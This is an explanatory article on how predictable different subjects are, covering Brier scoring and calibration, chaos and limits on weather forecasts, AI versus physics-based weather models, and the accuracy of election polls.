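# Which subjects resist prediction, and how to tell before trusting an AI forecaster

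## What does it mean to say that something can be predicted?

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen or how probable an event is. Weather services, pollsters, seismologists and economists all do it, and many of their questions have a yes-or-no answer that people will know by a set date. Will it rain tomorrow? Will the governing party win next week's election? Will a large earthquake strike a given region this year? Will the economy enter a recession within twelve months? A forecaster can give a probability for each, and "30%" looks equally exact in all four cases.

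The same probability can rest on very different evidence. A 30% chance of rain may be based on satellite pictures and a method that meteorologists have checked against thousands of earlier days. A 30% chance of a large earthquake may only reflect how often large earthquakes have struck that region over past centuries, in which case the forecast was the same last year. The difference matters to anyone who puts such questions to an AI forecaster, which is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, often using search tools and several steps of analysis. In 2026 AI forecasters roughly matched the best human forecasters on some benchmarks. They will answer all four questions in a single reply, and the user needs some way to tell how far to trust each answer.

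### Question, horizon and information

Even within one subject, how well something can be predicted depends on what exactly the forecaster has to predict, on the horizon (the time between making the forecast and the event), and on the information available. People often overlook these differences by calling whole subjects predictable, like astronomy, or unpredictable, like economics. In *Forecasting and Uncertainty*, a survey of many fields, Makridakis and Bakas conclude that forecasters can predict some events accurately and others not at all, and that most fall in between.

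The water level in a harbour combines a tide, driven by the moon and sun, with a surge, driven by wind and air pressure, and the tide can be predicted much further ahead. According to NOC Innovations' *What are tides?*, an introduction from the UK's National Oceanography Centre, oceanographers can predict tides accurately many years ahead, as long as the coastline and seabed keep their shape. They can predict surges only a few days ahead, and less accurately. Shipping has adapted to this difference. The tidal prediction manual from NOAA, the US ocean agency, notes that many tankers and container ships time their arrivals by the predicted high water, while mariners have begun to use live measurements for decisions on the water.

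Astronomy also has horizons, but much longer ones. NASA's *Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* contains a map for each of the 11,898 solar eclipses between 2000 BCE and the year 3000. The Earth's rate of rotation is slightly uncertain, which affects which places on the ground will lie in the shadow. Over far longer periods, the positions of the planets themselves become unpredictable. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, describes calculations in which an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The error multiplies by ten every 10 million years, so an astronomer who measured the starting position ten times more precisely would gain only another 10 million years. Scientists use the word chaos for this kind of growth,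 in which tiny differences in the starting state lead to futures that no longer resemble each other.

Hurricane forecasts lose accuracy over days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the US National Hurricane Center's 2025 forecasts with the paths the storms took. In the Atlantic, forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead and 162 at five days ahead.

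Economists have turned the same idea into a definition. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, compare the expected loss from a short-run forecast with that from a long-run one, where "loss" is the penalty the user attaches to errors. If a forecast for next quarter is likely to be as far off as one for the distant future, current information doesn't improve it, and the quantity is unpredictable at that horizon. The smaller the short-run loss is relative to the long-run loss, the more predictable the quantity is. Users of the measure must choose the horizons, the information and the penalty, and different choices can give different results for the same economy.

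### Scoring probabilities

A single probability forecast is almost never simply right or wrong. If a forecaster gives rain 30% and it rains, the forecaster may still have judged the odds well. Evaluation therefore needs many forecasts and a score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one that remains in wide use. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The average over all the forecasts is the Brier score. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain separately, so the figures in the original paper are twice as large as modern ones.)

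The squaring has a purpose. Brier was a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could "play" a badly designed scoring system by writing down something other than what they believed. Suppose that rain has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*. The score to expect is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever probability the forecaster states. The second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the score. Brier remarked that a forecaster who used only zeros and ones without being able to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

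A Brier score still means little until there is something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a baseline, a simple forecast that a better method must beat. The base rate often serves: how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable past cases. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

skill = 1 − (score ÷ baseline score).

Brier's paper contains an example of ten real forecasts, with rain on three occasions. On the modern scale the forecaster scored about 0.095. Giving 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill was about 55%, although ten forecasts are far too few to rule out luck. Nobody could have known that 30% rate beforehand. A forecaster relying on an older climate record of, say, 20% would have scored 0.22, so a base rate taken from the test period is a slightly stricter baseline than anyone could have used at the time.

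The formula also works for other kinds of error. Cangialosi and colleagues apply it to errors measured as distances. Their baseline uses the past behaviour of storms and the current storm's motion, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. Against this baseline, the skill of the 2025 Atlantic track forecasts was 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 and 60 hours. The two-day forecasts had larger errors than the 12-hour forecasts but more skill, because the baseline's error grew faster than theirs. Growing error alone is therefore a poor guide to where predictability ends.

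A weak baseline can make almost any method look good. Makridakis and Taleb (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, examined 13,648 days of weather in Amsterdam, where it rained on 50.6% of days. Guessing that each day would repeat the one before was right 69.4% of the time. Expressed as a probability, that rule has a Brier score of 0.212, compared with 0.25 for the base rate, so it shows 15% skill without any meteorology. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows the same effect with forecasts of average European summer temperature, issued one to three months ahead for the years 1983 to 2009. Measured by a relative of the Brier score for quantities such as temperature, the forecasts reduced error by more than a third relative to the long-run average, but by less than a quarter relative to the previous summer's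 temperature. Summers had been getting warmer, and the previous summer's temperature already reflected part of that trend. Siegert recommends using as the baseline whatever forecast people would fall back on if the real one were unavailable.

### Calibration, resolution and a worked example

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the score into three terms:

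Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Calculating them starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability will happen. Calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. It measures how far the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

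In a place where it rains on 30 days out of 100, the outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on 30% of those days. But all the forecasts fall into one group, whose frequency of rain equals the base rate, so resolution is zero. The score is therefore 0.21, and the forecaster has no skill.

A second forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 25 of the days and 13.3% on the other 75. It rains on 20 of the first group and 10 of the second, so calibration is again perfect. Resolution is now 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.133 − 0.3)², or about 0.083, and the score falls to about 0.127.

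A third forecaster picks out the same 25 days but is overconfident, giving 100% on those and 0% on the rest. That forecaster is entirely wrong on 15 days and scores 0.15.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0% |
| 80% on 25 days, 13.3% on 75 days | 0 | 0.083 | 0.127 | 40% |
| 100% on the same 25 days, 0% on 75 days | 0.023 | 0.083 | 0.150 | 29% |

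The third forecaster has the worst calibration of the three but is still much more useful than the first. A user who kept records could correct the forecasts by reading every "100%" as 80% and every "0%" as 13.3%. Zhu and Ebert's notes on forecast verification give the general rule that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot supply resolution. Brier's data include a real example, a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts that gave it a probability of 80% or more, but it was much rarer after the low forecasts. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones but assigned them the wrong probabilities.

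Good calibration alone therefore does not show that a subject is predictable. An AI forecaster that answered every earthquake question with the historical frequency could be very well calibrated without giving its users any information about when to expect an earthquake. Brier noted in the original paper that a close match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones are usually those near 0% or 100%.

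Comparing raw scores across subjects can mislead in a similar way. If an event happens in 1% of cases, anyone who always forecasts 1% scores 0.0099. That looks far better than the second rain forecaster's 0.127, but it takes no skill. The whole score comes from outcome uncertainty, which, as Zhu and Ebert point out, has nothing to do with the quality of the forecast. An AI forecaster's low average score may only mean that its test contained many questions with obvious answers.

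### The predictability ceiling

Skill measures what forecasters achieve now. The predictability ceiling is the best skill any forecaster could reach with the information available at a given horizon. A forecaster at the ceiling would have no calibration error, so the ceiling depends on how much resolution the information allows.

Successful forecasts are stronger evidence about the ceiling than failed ones. If a forecaster shows 40% skill over enough cases to rule out luck, the ceiling is at least 40%. If every forecaster shows zero skill, the ceiling may be zero, or people may not yet have found the right method. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in hurricane forecasts at 24 to 72 hours have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades, so anyone who had decided in the early 2000s that forecasts were near their ceiling would have been wrong. Researchers can estimate the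 ceiling by experiment for some subjects, but for most they have only the record of past attempts.

Discussions of how accurate a forecast can be usually separate chance in the event (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance in the forecaster (epistemic uncertainty). Coin flips are the standard example of chance. Makridakis and Taleb note that the best forecast for ten flips is five heads, and that the probability of getting exactly five is 0.246. Studying earlier flips won't improve this forecast, but the forecaster knows precisely how uncertain the result is. Ignorance, unlike chance, is something a person could in principle remove by learning more.

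The border between chance and ignorance depends on what the observer can measure. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, gives the example of two classes of object that overlap when an observer measures one feature. The overlap looks like chance, but a second feature may separate the classes completely, which would show that the observer was only ignorant. The same applies to the rain example. To someone who has only a calendar, the whole 0.21 of outcome uncertainty looks like chance. If the second forecaster's advantage comes from a barometer, the barometer accounts for 0.083 of that, and the remaining 0.127 looks like chance until someone installs a radar. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) contains a general proof that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves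 the resolution term. The proof concerns the improvement that the information makes possible, which a real forecaster may not achieve if they misread the barometer.

New information can therefore raise the ceiling, and a shorter horizon often does so because more information has arrived by the time the forecast is made. Changes in the world can also make old information worthless. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish ordinary random variation, unexpected outliers, and unforeseen shifts in the probabilities themselves. The Oxford Martin School illustrates all three with dice. Three sixes in a row should come up once in 216 tries on average, which is ordinary chance. Ten in a row is an outlier that should come up about once in 60 million tries. It will happen to somebody eventually, but nobody can predict when. If a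 cheat has hidden a magnet that favours sixes, however, the calculated odds are wrong, and a player's long experience with fair dice doesn't help. Forecasters call such a shift a regime change. Of the three, it is the hardest to allow for when judging a forecaster by past scores, because those scores come from before the change.

Even when nobody can predict the timing of an event, past events may support a useful estimate of its probability. Makridakis and Bakas give the example of the oil price collapse, which most forecasters missed and which took the price under $45 a barrel by January 2015. They argue that nobody could have predicted its exact timing or size. But the price had already fallen once from $38 in January 1981 to $11.50 in July 1986, so an oil exporter had reason to treat another collapse as a real possibility and prepare for it.

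### Why the ceiling is lower for some questions

Four causes account for much of the difference between the questions about rain, the election, the earthquake and the recession.

- Hidden states. The information that would settle the question exists but nobody can observe it. Stations and satellites measure the atmosphere all day, while the stress on a fault lies kilometres underground.
- Chaos. Forecasters can measure the starting state, but small errors in the measurement grow until they swamp the forecast. For planets this takes tens of millions of years, for weather a matter of weeks.
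- Few past cases. A meteorologist who gives 80% chances of rain can find out within a season whether they are too high. An economist may see only a handful of recessions in a career, which is too few to fix a base rate with confidence or to tell skill from luck.
- Reactions to the forecast. A tide does not respond to a tide table. Voters, investors and governments do read forecasts, and a government that believes a recession is coming may cut taxes to prevent it.

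Several of these problems can affect one question at once. Recessions are hard to forecast because there are few past cases, people react to the forecasts, and the current state of the economy is partly hidden. Official figures for the current quarter arrive late, and statisticians keep revising them.

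## Why did weather forecasts improve, and where do they stop?

Weather services have forecast the same things for decades and recorded how accurate their forecasts were, so their progress is easy to measure. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, rates its four-day forecasts as accurate as its one-day forecasts were 30 years earlier, according to Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate*. This gain fits the common rule of thumb that forecasts of a given accuracy reach about one day further ahead each decade.

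The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts many national services build on, has improved at about the same pace. Its five-day forecasts of pressure patterns became "highly accurate" by the early 2000s, and its seven-day forecasts were reaching that standard by 2024. Its ten-day forecasts had also improved but still fell short. In the 1960s and 1970s, hurricane forecasters' three-day forecasts missed a storm's position by more than 400 nautical miles on average. By 2025, even their five-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by less than half as much.

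### What made the forecasts better

Meteorologists know the equations that govern how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, takes values for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box, and calculates what they will be a short time later. It repeats this step until it reaches the day being forecast. Forecasters therefore don't have to find a past day that closely resembles today and hope the weather develops the same way. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The equations also hold for weather that nobody has recorded. The models are weakest on anything smaller than a grid box, such as an individual cloud, which modellers have to approximate.

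A model also needs a starting state. Satellites, ground stations and weather balloons supply observations, and weather services combine them with the model's own recent output to fill the gaps. The coverage and precision of observations have both improved greatly. Comparing countries suggests how much observations matter, since the physics is the same everywhere. Linsenmeier and Shrader, cited by Our World in Data, found that in some low-income countries the forecast for tomorrow can be worse than a rich country's forecast for a week ahead. Poorer countries have far fewer ground stations and balloons, and these report less often. They also spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather services, so observations may not explain the whole gap.

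Faster computers allow a finer grid. The Met Office once used squares 90 kilometres wide and now uses squares as narrow as 1.5 kilometres, so 3,600 of the smallest squares fit into one of the old ones.

A less obvious cause of the improvement is that forecasts are scored against the actual weather. A service that issues two forecasts a day learns the result of about 730 forecasts a year at every horizon, so it soon finds out whether a change to its model has helped. It can also use old errors to correct new forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors in ECMWF's temperature forecasts from 2018 and 2019 at each place and used them to correct the forecasts for 2022. This reduced the error three days ahead by 14%, without any change to the weather model.

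### Chaos and the doubling of errors

Forecasters never know the exact starting state of the atmosphere. In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a study of three simple equations for rising and sinking air. The equations contain no randomness, but two runs from almost identical starts ended up completely different because the small difference between them kept growing. Small differences also grow in calculations of the planets' orbits, but they take millions of years to do so, compared with days in the atmosphere.

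Suppose that errors double every two days, and that a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches a certain level. If the error starts at 1/32 of that level, it needs five doublings to get there (1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1), so the forecast lasts ten days. Now suppose that the weather service halves its starting error, perhaps by launching expensive new satellites. It starts at 1/64 and gains one doubling, which is two days. In general,

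useful days = doubling time × log₂(useless level ÷ starting error).

In a 30-day forecast, the error would double 15 times, and the starting error would need to be 1,024 times smaller than the original one. Gaining one day per decade through better starting data alone would require cutting the starting error by 29% every decade.

Progress in this example is slow but never has to stop, because each further halving of the starting error adds another two days. In 1969 Lorenz described a worse possibility. Motions in the atmosphere range from gusts and thunderstorms to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Errors in the small motions grow fastest and then spread to the larger ones. The smaller the starting error, the faster it doubles at first. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the chaos in Lorenz's 1963 equations, where small errors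 grow at a rate that doesn't depend on their size.

For a second made-up example, suppose the error's last doubling before the forecast becomes useless takes three days, and each earlier doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one after it. With a starting error of 1/32, the forecast lasts 3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + 1.54 + 1.23 days, or about ten, as before. Halving the starting error now adds only about one day, and halving it again adds about 0.8. Each further halving adds less, so the total would stay under a predictability ceiling of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15 days, however accurate the instruments became.

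Estimates of how far ahead weather can usefully be forecast have varied. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. Later experiments put the limit slightly later. In one, researchers estimated that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed models twice from nearly identical starting conditions and found that the differences stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. In practice, a single forecast currently stops being useful at around ten days.

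### Ensembles: knowing which days to trust

Forecasters cannot remove the starting error, but they can estimate how much it will affect a particular forecast. They run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the observations, and usually vary the approximations for small-scale processes too. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and ECMWF's has 50 members. If 15 of them show rain in a town on Saturday, the simplest forecast is a 30% chance of rain.

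The atmosphere is more sensitive to small changes in its starting state on some days than on others. The ensemble's spread, the amount by which its members differ, estimates in advance how predictable a given day is. If all 50 runs give nearly the same temperature for Saturday, small errors in the starting state matter little for that forecast. If the runs range from 12 to 25 degrees, a forecaster should not rely on any one of them.

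The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America shows how forecasts become less specific further ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2024) recount in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* that ECMWF predicted the event well at least seven days ahead, though not its full strength. About 11 days ahead, the ensemble average showed only a much weaker heatwave. One ensemble member was almost exactly right, but nobody could have known at the time which one, so the useful information was that extreme heat was possible.

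This works only if the spread matches the forecasts' eventual errors. Wessel and colleagues checked this for temperatures near the ground in 2022. The ideal ratio of spread to error is 1. ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble had a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short horizons and about 0.88 at five days, so its members' forecasts were too similar to one another. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, all of ECMWF's members were too cool at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. A forecaster who took their agreement for certainty would have been badly wrong. Statistical correction largely fixes the spread on average, and weather services routinely apply it before publishing a forecast.

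### The dispute over the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim argue that the limit of weather prediction may lie far beyond two weeks. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. For two starting times on every day of 2020, they ran a forecast from the standard reconstruction of the weather at that moment, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated which small changes to the starting values would have reduced the error. They then made those changes and reran the forecast, repeating the process up to 100 times per stage. The first stage aimed to match the first two days of weather, and each later stage extended the target by three days.

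The adjusted starting conditions reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in each of the 732 cases. Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure of how well forecast pressure patterns match real ones. They remained detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days.

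No weather service could have issued these forecasts, because the method chooses the starting state using the weather of the following weeks, which a forecast is supposed to predict. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions, so observers at the time could not have told the good starts from countless bad ones. Adding the average adjustment to every start, instead of the one chosen in hindsight for each date, reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. The adjustments also had to be far more precise than any thermometer reading. Beyond 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which holds about seven significant digits, to 64-bit arithmetic.

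The experiment can't help with tomorrow's forecast, but it could still help show how far ahead weather can be predicted. If some starting state produces an accurate forecast for a month, the limit may be further away than most meteorologists believe. But Vonich and Hakim found these starting states using GraphCast, and they worked much less well in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. There the improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that the adjustments partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In their earlier work on the 2021 heatwave, Vonich and Hakim saw similar gains in both models and concluded that such faults hardly mattered, but the larger sample doesn't support that conclusion.

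A more basic objection is that GraphCast may lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. When researchers make a tiny change to the starting conditions of a physics-based model, the difference between the original and changed runs grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such rapid growth in the AI models they trained, where small differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather has separately trained versions with different time steps. The version that moves in 24-hour steps shows no rapid early growth and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version comes much closer to showing that growth, and its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

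The same team repeated the test in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere whose true equations they knew. In a neural network trained only on the large, slow variables, errors grew about one-eighth as fast as in the true system. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that newer AI models designed to produce ensembles also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of errors. Their evidence is weaker because they used a single starting date and the clearest failure came from one of the four models, NeuralGCM.

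Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors affect large weather patterns only weakly, because their adjusted forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which contains thunderstorms and gusts. They may be right, but hindsight makes the match hard to interpret. GraphCast is chaotic, with small differences doubling about once a day, so someone who already knows the outcome can steer the model towards it by slightly changing the starting state. A month-long match obtained this way is weak evidence that the atmosphere's real starting state had already determined the month's weather. How far ahead weather can be predicted remains an open question. In practice, averaging an ensemble can extend some skill to about 23 days, but for a particular date a month away, a forecaster can offer little more than the base rate for the season.

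### AI weather models in late 2026

AI weather models may forecast so well partly because they do not reproduce the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the models learn the average influence of small motions on large ones without taking on the errors that grow in the small ones. The models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed weather, and they do not solve the physical equations. They are not language models, though a language model with search tools can look up their forecasts. They produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Most of them still depend on the older system, because they start from an estimate of the current weather that a centre such as ECMWF makes with its physics-based model.

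The best AI models are more accurate on average than physics-based models. Wessel and colleagues compared two Google DeepMind ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 had 25% less error than ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead, and WeatherGen had 17% less. Both also beat ECMWF's forecasts after statistical correction.

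AI models have also done very well on hurricane tracks. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had so far been the year's most accurate in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. The model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the second season running, even though the center's forecasters had been using it since 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, the model placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. Isaias is only one storm, so it is weaker evidence than the two seasons of scores.

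### Record-breaking weather

AI models may struggle to predict record-breaking weather because the past weather they are trained on includes few or no examples of such extremes. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using events in 2018 and 2020 that broke local records for the month. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, had larger errors on record heat, cold and wind than HRES, ECMWF's detailed single physics-based forecast, at nearly all horizons. The further an event went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

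Several later papers dispute this conclusion. The AI models in the study give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to keep the average error small. GraphCast's developers used the squared error, which rewards predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather's developers used the absolute error, which rewards predicting the median. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 41 degrees and a 70% chance of 36, and the record is 40. The mean is 37.5 and the median is 36, so neither kind of model will forecast a record, even if it has the odds right. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which will sometimes reach 41. If researchers examine only the days on which a record was broken, they count the records HRES forecast correctly but leave out its false alarms.

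*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. Zhang also led the original study. The 2026 results for heat records, for forecasts one to ten days ahead, were as follows.

| Model | Records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
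| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms, so which model is better depends on how harmful a missed heatwave is compared with a needless warning. Biegert and colleagues also found that the four models contained roughly the same amount of information about records and differed mainly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings once all forecasts had received the same statistical correction. Zhang and colleagues had foreseen the problem of false alarms and repeated their comparison on the cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

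Comparing ensembles avoids much of this difficulty because both forecasts give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's uncorrected physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better. Its lead shrank to 10% when they scored the forecasts against weather station measurements instead of ECMWF's own reconstruction of the weather. When they used ERA5, another widely used reconstruction, ECMWF's ensemble did better at some times of day. The two reconstructions often differ on whether a record was set.

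In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. Two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on record heat and cold. Three also beat it on record wind, but the fourth, a deliberately small model, did much worse. The AI ensembles' advantage on heat was larger for events far beyond the old record, but this finding needs caution because only 28 such cases remained in the data, and some probably belonged to the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without such extreme heat. ECMWF's ensemble forecast it about eight times as often as it occurred, perhaps partly because the thresholds came from ERA5, whose climate differs slightly from that of ECMWF's model.

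On this evidence, the claim that AI models cannot forecast unprecedented weather is too strong, at least for temperature. The evidence for wind is less clear, and neither ensemble study covered extreme rain. Both studies used the 2022 version of ECMWF's ensemble, which has since gained a finer grid. Google has also begun running an experimental successor to WeatherNext 2. The AI models' advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. For heat records, Van Velthoven and colleagues measured it at 18 to 34% at two days and 2 to 10% at ten days.

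## How good are election forecasts?

In the last week of a campaign, polls since 2000 have been about as accurate as polls in the 1940s and 1950s. Election forecasting looks far more sophisticated than it did a generation ago, because websites now publish daily probabilities that a party will win, which statistical models calculate from hundreds of polls. But the polling record doesn't support many people's assumption that forecasters have made the kind of progress meteorologists have.

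### Why the last weeks are easier than the last months

Elections are fairly predictable close to the vote, mainly because forecasters can ask people how they will vote. Most voters also stick with the same party. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that in the US midterm elections of November 2026, 91% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 chose a Republican for the House of Representatives, and 97% of Kamala Harris's voters chose a Democrat. The election date is also fixed, so pollsters can ask just beforehand, when people have little time left to change their minds.

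Polls predict election results less accurately the further ahead they are taken. Jennings and Wlezien (2018), in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They averaged each day's polls and compared each party's share with its share of the vote. The average error was close to 4 percentage points 150 to 200 days before the election, about 3 points at 50 days and under 2 on the eve of the vote.

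In presidential elections, where voters decide later, the error 200 days ahead was 5.9 points. In a two-candidate race, an error of that size in one candidate's share changes the gap between them by almost 12 points, enough to reverse most leads.

Opinion also moves more during campaigns in some periods than in others. The blog post *What's gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) notes that US polls moved by about 3 points in the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and about 9 points in 1976. Recent campaigns have been much steadier, according to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024). A forecaster who assumes this stability will continue can be more confident months ahead, but will be overconfident if large swings return.

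### From polls to a probability

*Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) describes how forecasters combine polls, political and economic conditions, and a statistical model of how opinion changes. A typical calculation has four steps.

1. Average the polls, giving more weight to recent and larger ones.
2. Correct for each pollster's leaning. If one firm usually shows a party 2 points higher than other firms do in the same race, subtract 2 points from its figure.
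3. Add economic and historical indicators, such as economic growth, the president's popularity and how each district voted last time. These matter most when the election is far off or polls are scarce.
4. Simulate the election thousands of times. In each run, the computer draws a random error for the whole country, further errors for groups of similar districts, and a separate one for each district. It adds them to the expected results and counts the seats. If a party wins a majority in 7,900 of 10,000 runs, its probability is 79%.

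The second step makes pollsters comparable with one another, but it cannot reveal an error they all make. The forecaster has to allow for a shared error in the fourth step by deciding how large the random errors should be, so two forecasters with the same polls can publish very different probabilities.

### Polls since the 1940s

Jennings and Wlezien found little change in the accuracy of final-week polls across 220 elections in 32 countries. The average error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 since 2000. They also examined 11 countries with regular polls since 1977, in case countries that began polling recently had hidden an improvement elsewhere. Errors did fall in those 11 countries, but the correlation between year and error was weak (−0.15).

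Pollsters have had to work harder to stay as accurate, because fewer people agree to take surveys. In the twenty years before the study, the share of people contacted who would take one fell from more than a third to under 10%. More polls and better statistical adjustment may have made up for this decline. The study ends in 2017, so it doesn't show that polling has greatly improved or that it has collapsed, as many claimed after 2016.

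### Errors that all the polls share

A poll's published margin of error usually covers only chance variation in who is sampled. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level US elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. The typical error on a candidate's share was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins imply. Ranges that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls but only 73% of Senate polls.

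Late changes of mind explain little of this, because polls taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as those taken a week before. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point to people pollsters fail to reach and to wrong guesses about who will vote. Pollsters tend to share these difficulties and use similar methods, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. On average, all the polls of a race shared about 2 points of error.

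Averaging cannot remove that part. Suppose that every poll of a race has a shared error of typically 2 points and a separate error of its own of typically 3. The typical error of an average of *n* polls is then

√(2² + 3² ÷ *n*).

Suppose polls share a typical error of 2 points, and each poll also has an independent error of typically 3 points. The typical error of their average is then 3.6 points for one poll, 2.2 for ten, and 2.02 for 100. Without the shared error, averaging 100 polls would reduce it to 0.3. An AI forecaster that looks up more polls runs into the same 2-point limit.

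Different races also share errors. In 2026 Democrats won all six Senate races that a leading rating service had called toss-ups (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). The chance of this would have been 1 in 64 if the races had been independent coin flips, and 1 in 2 if a single national error had decided all six. The actual chance was somewhere between, so a model that treats the races as independent will give much too narrow a range for the total number of seats.

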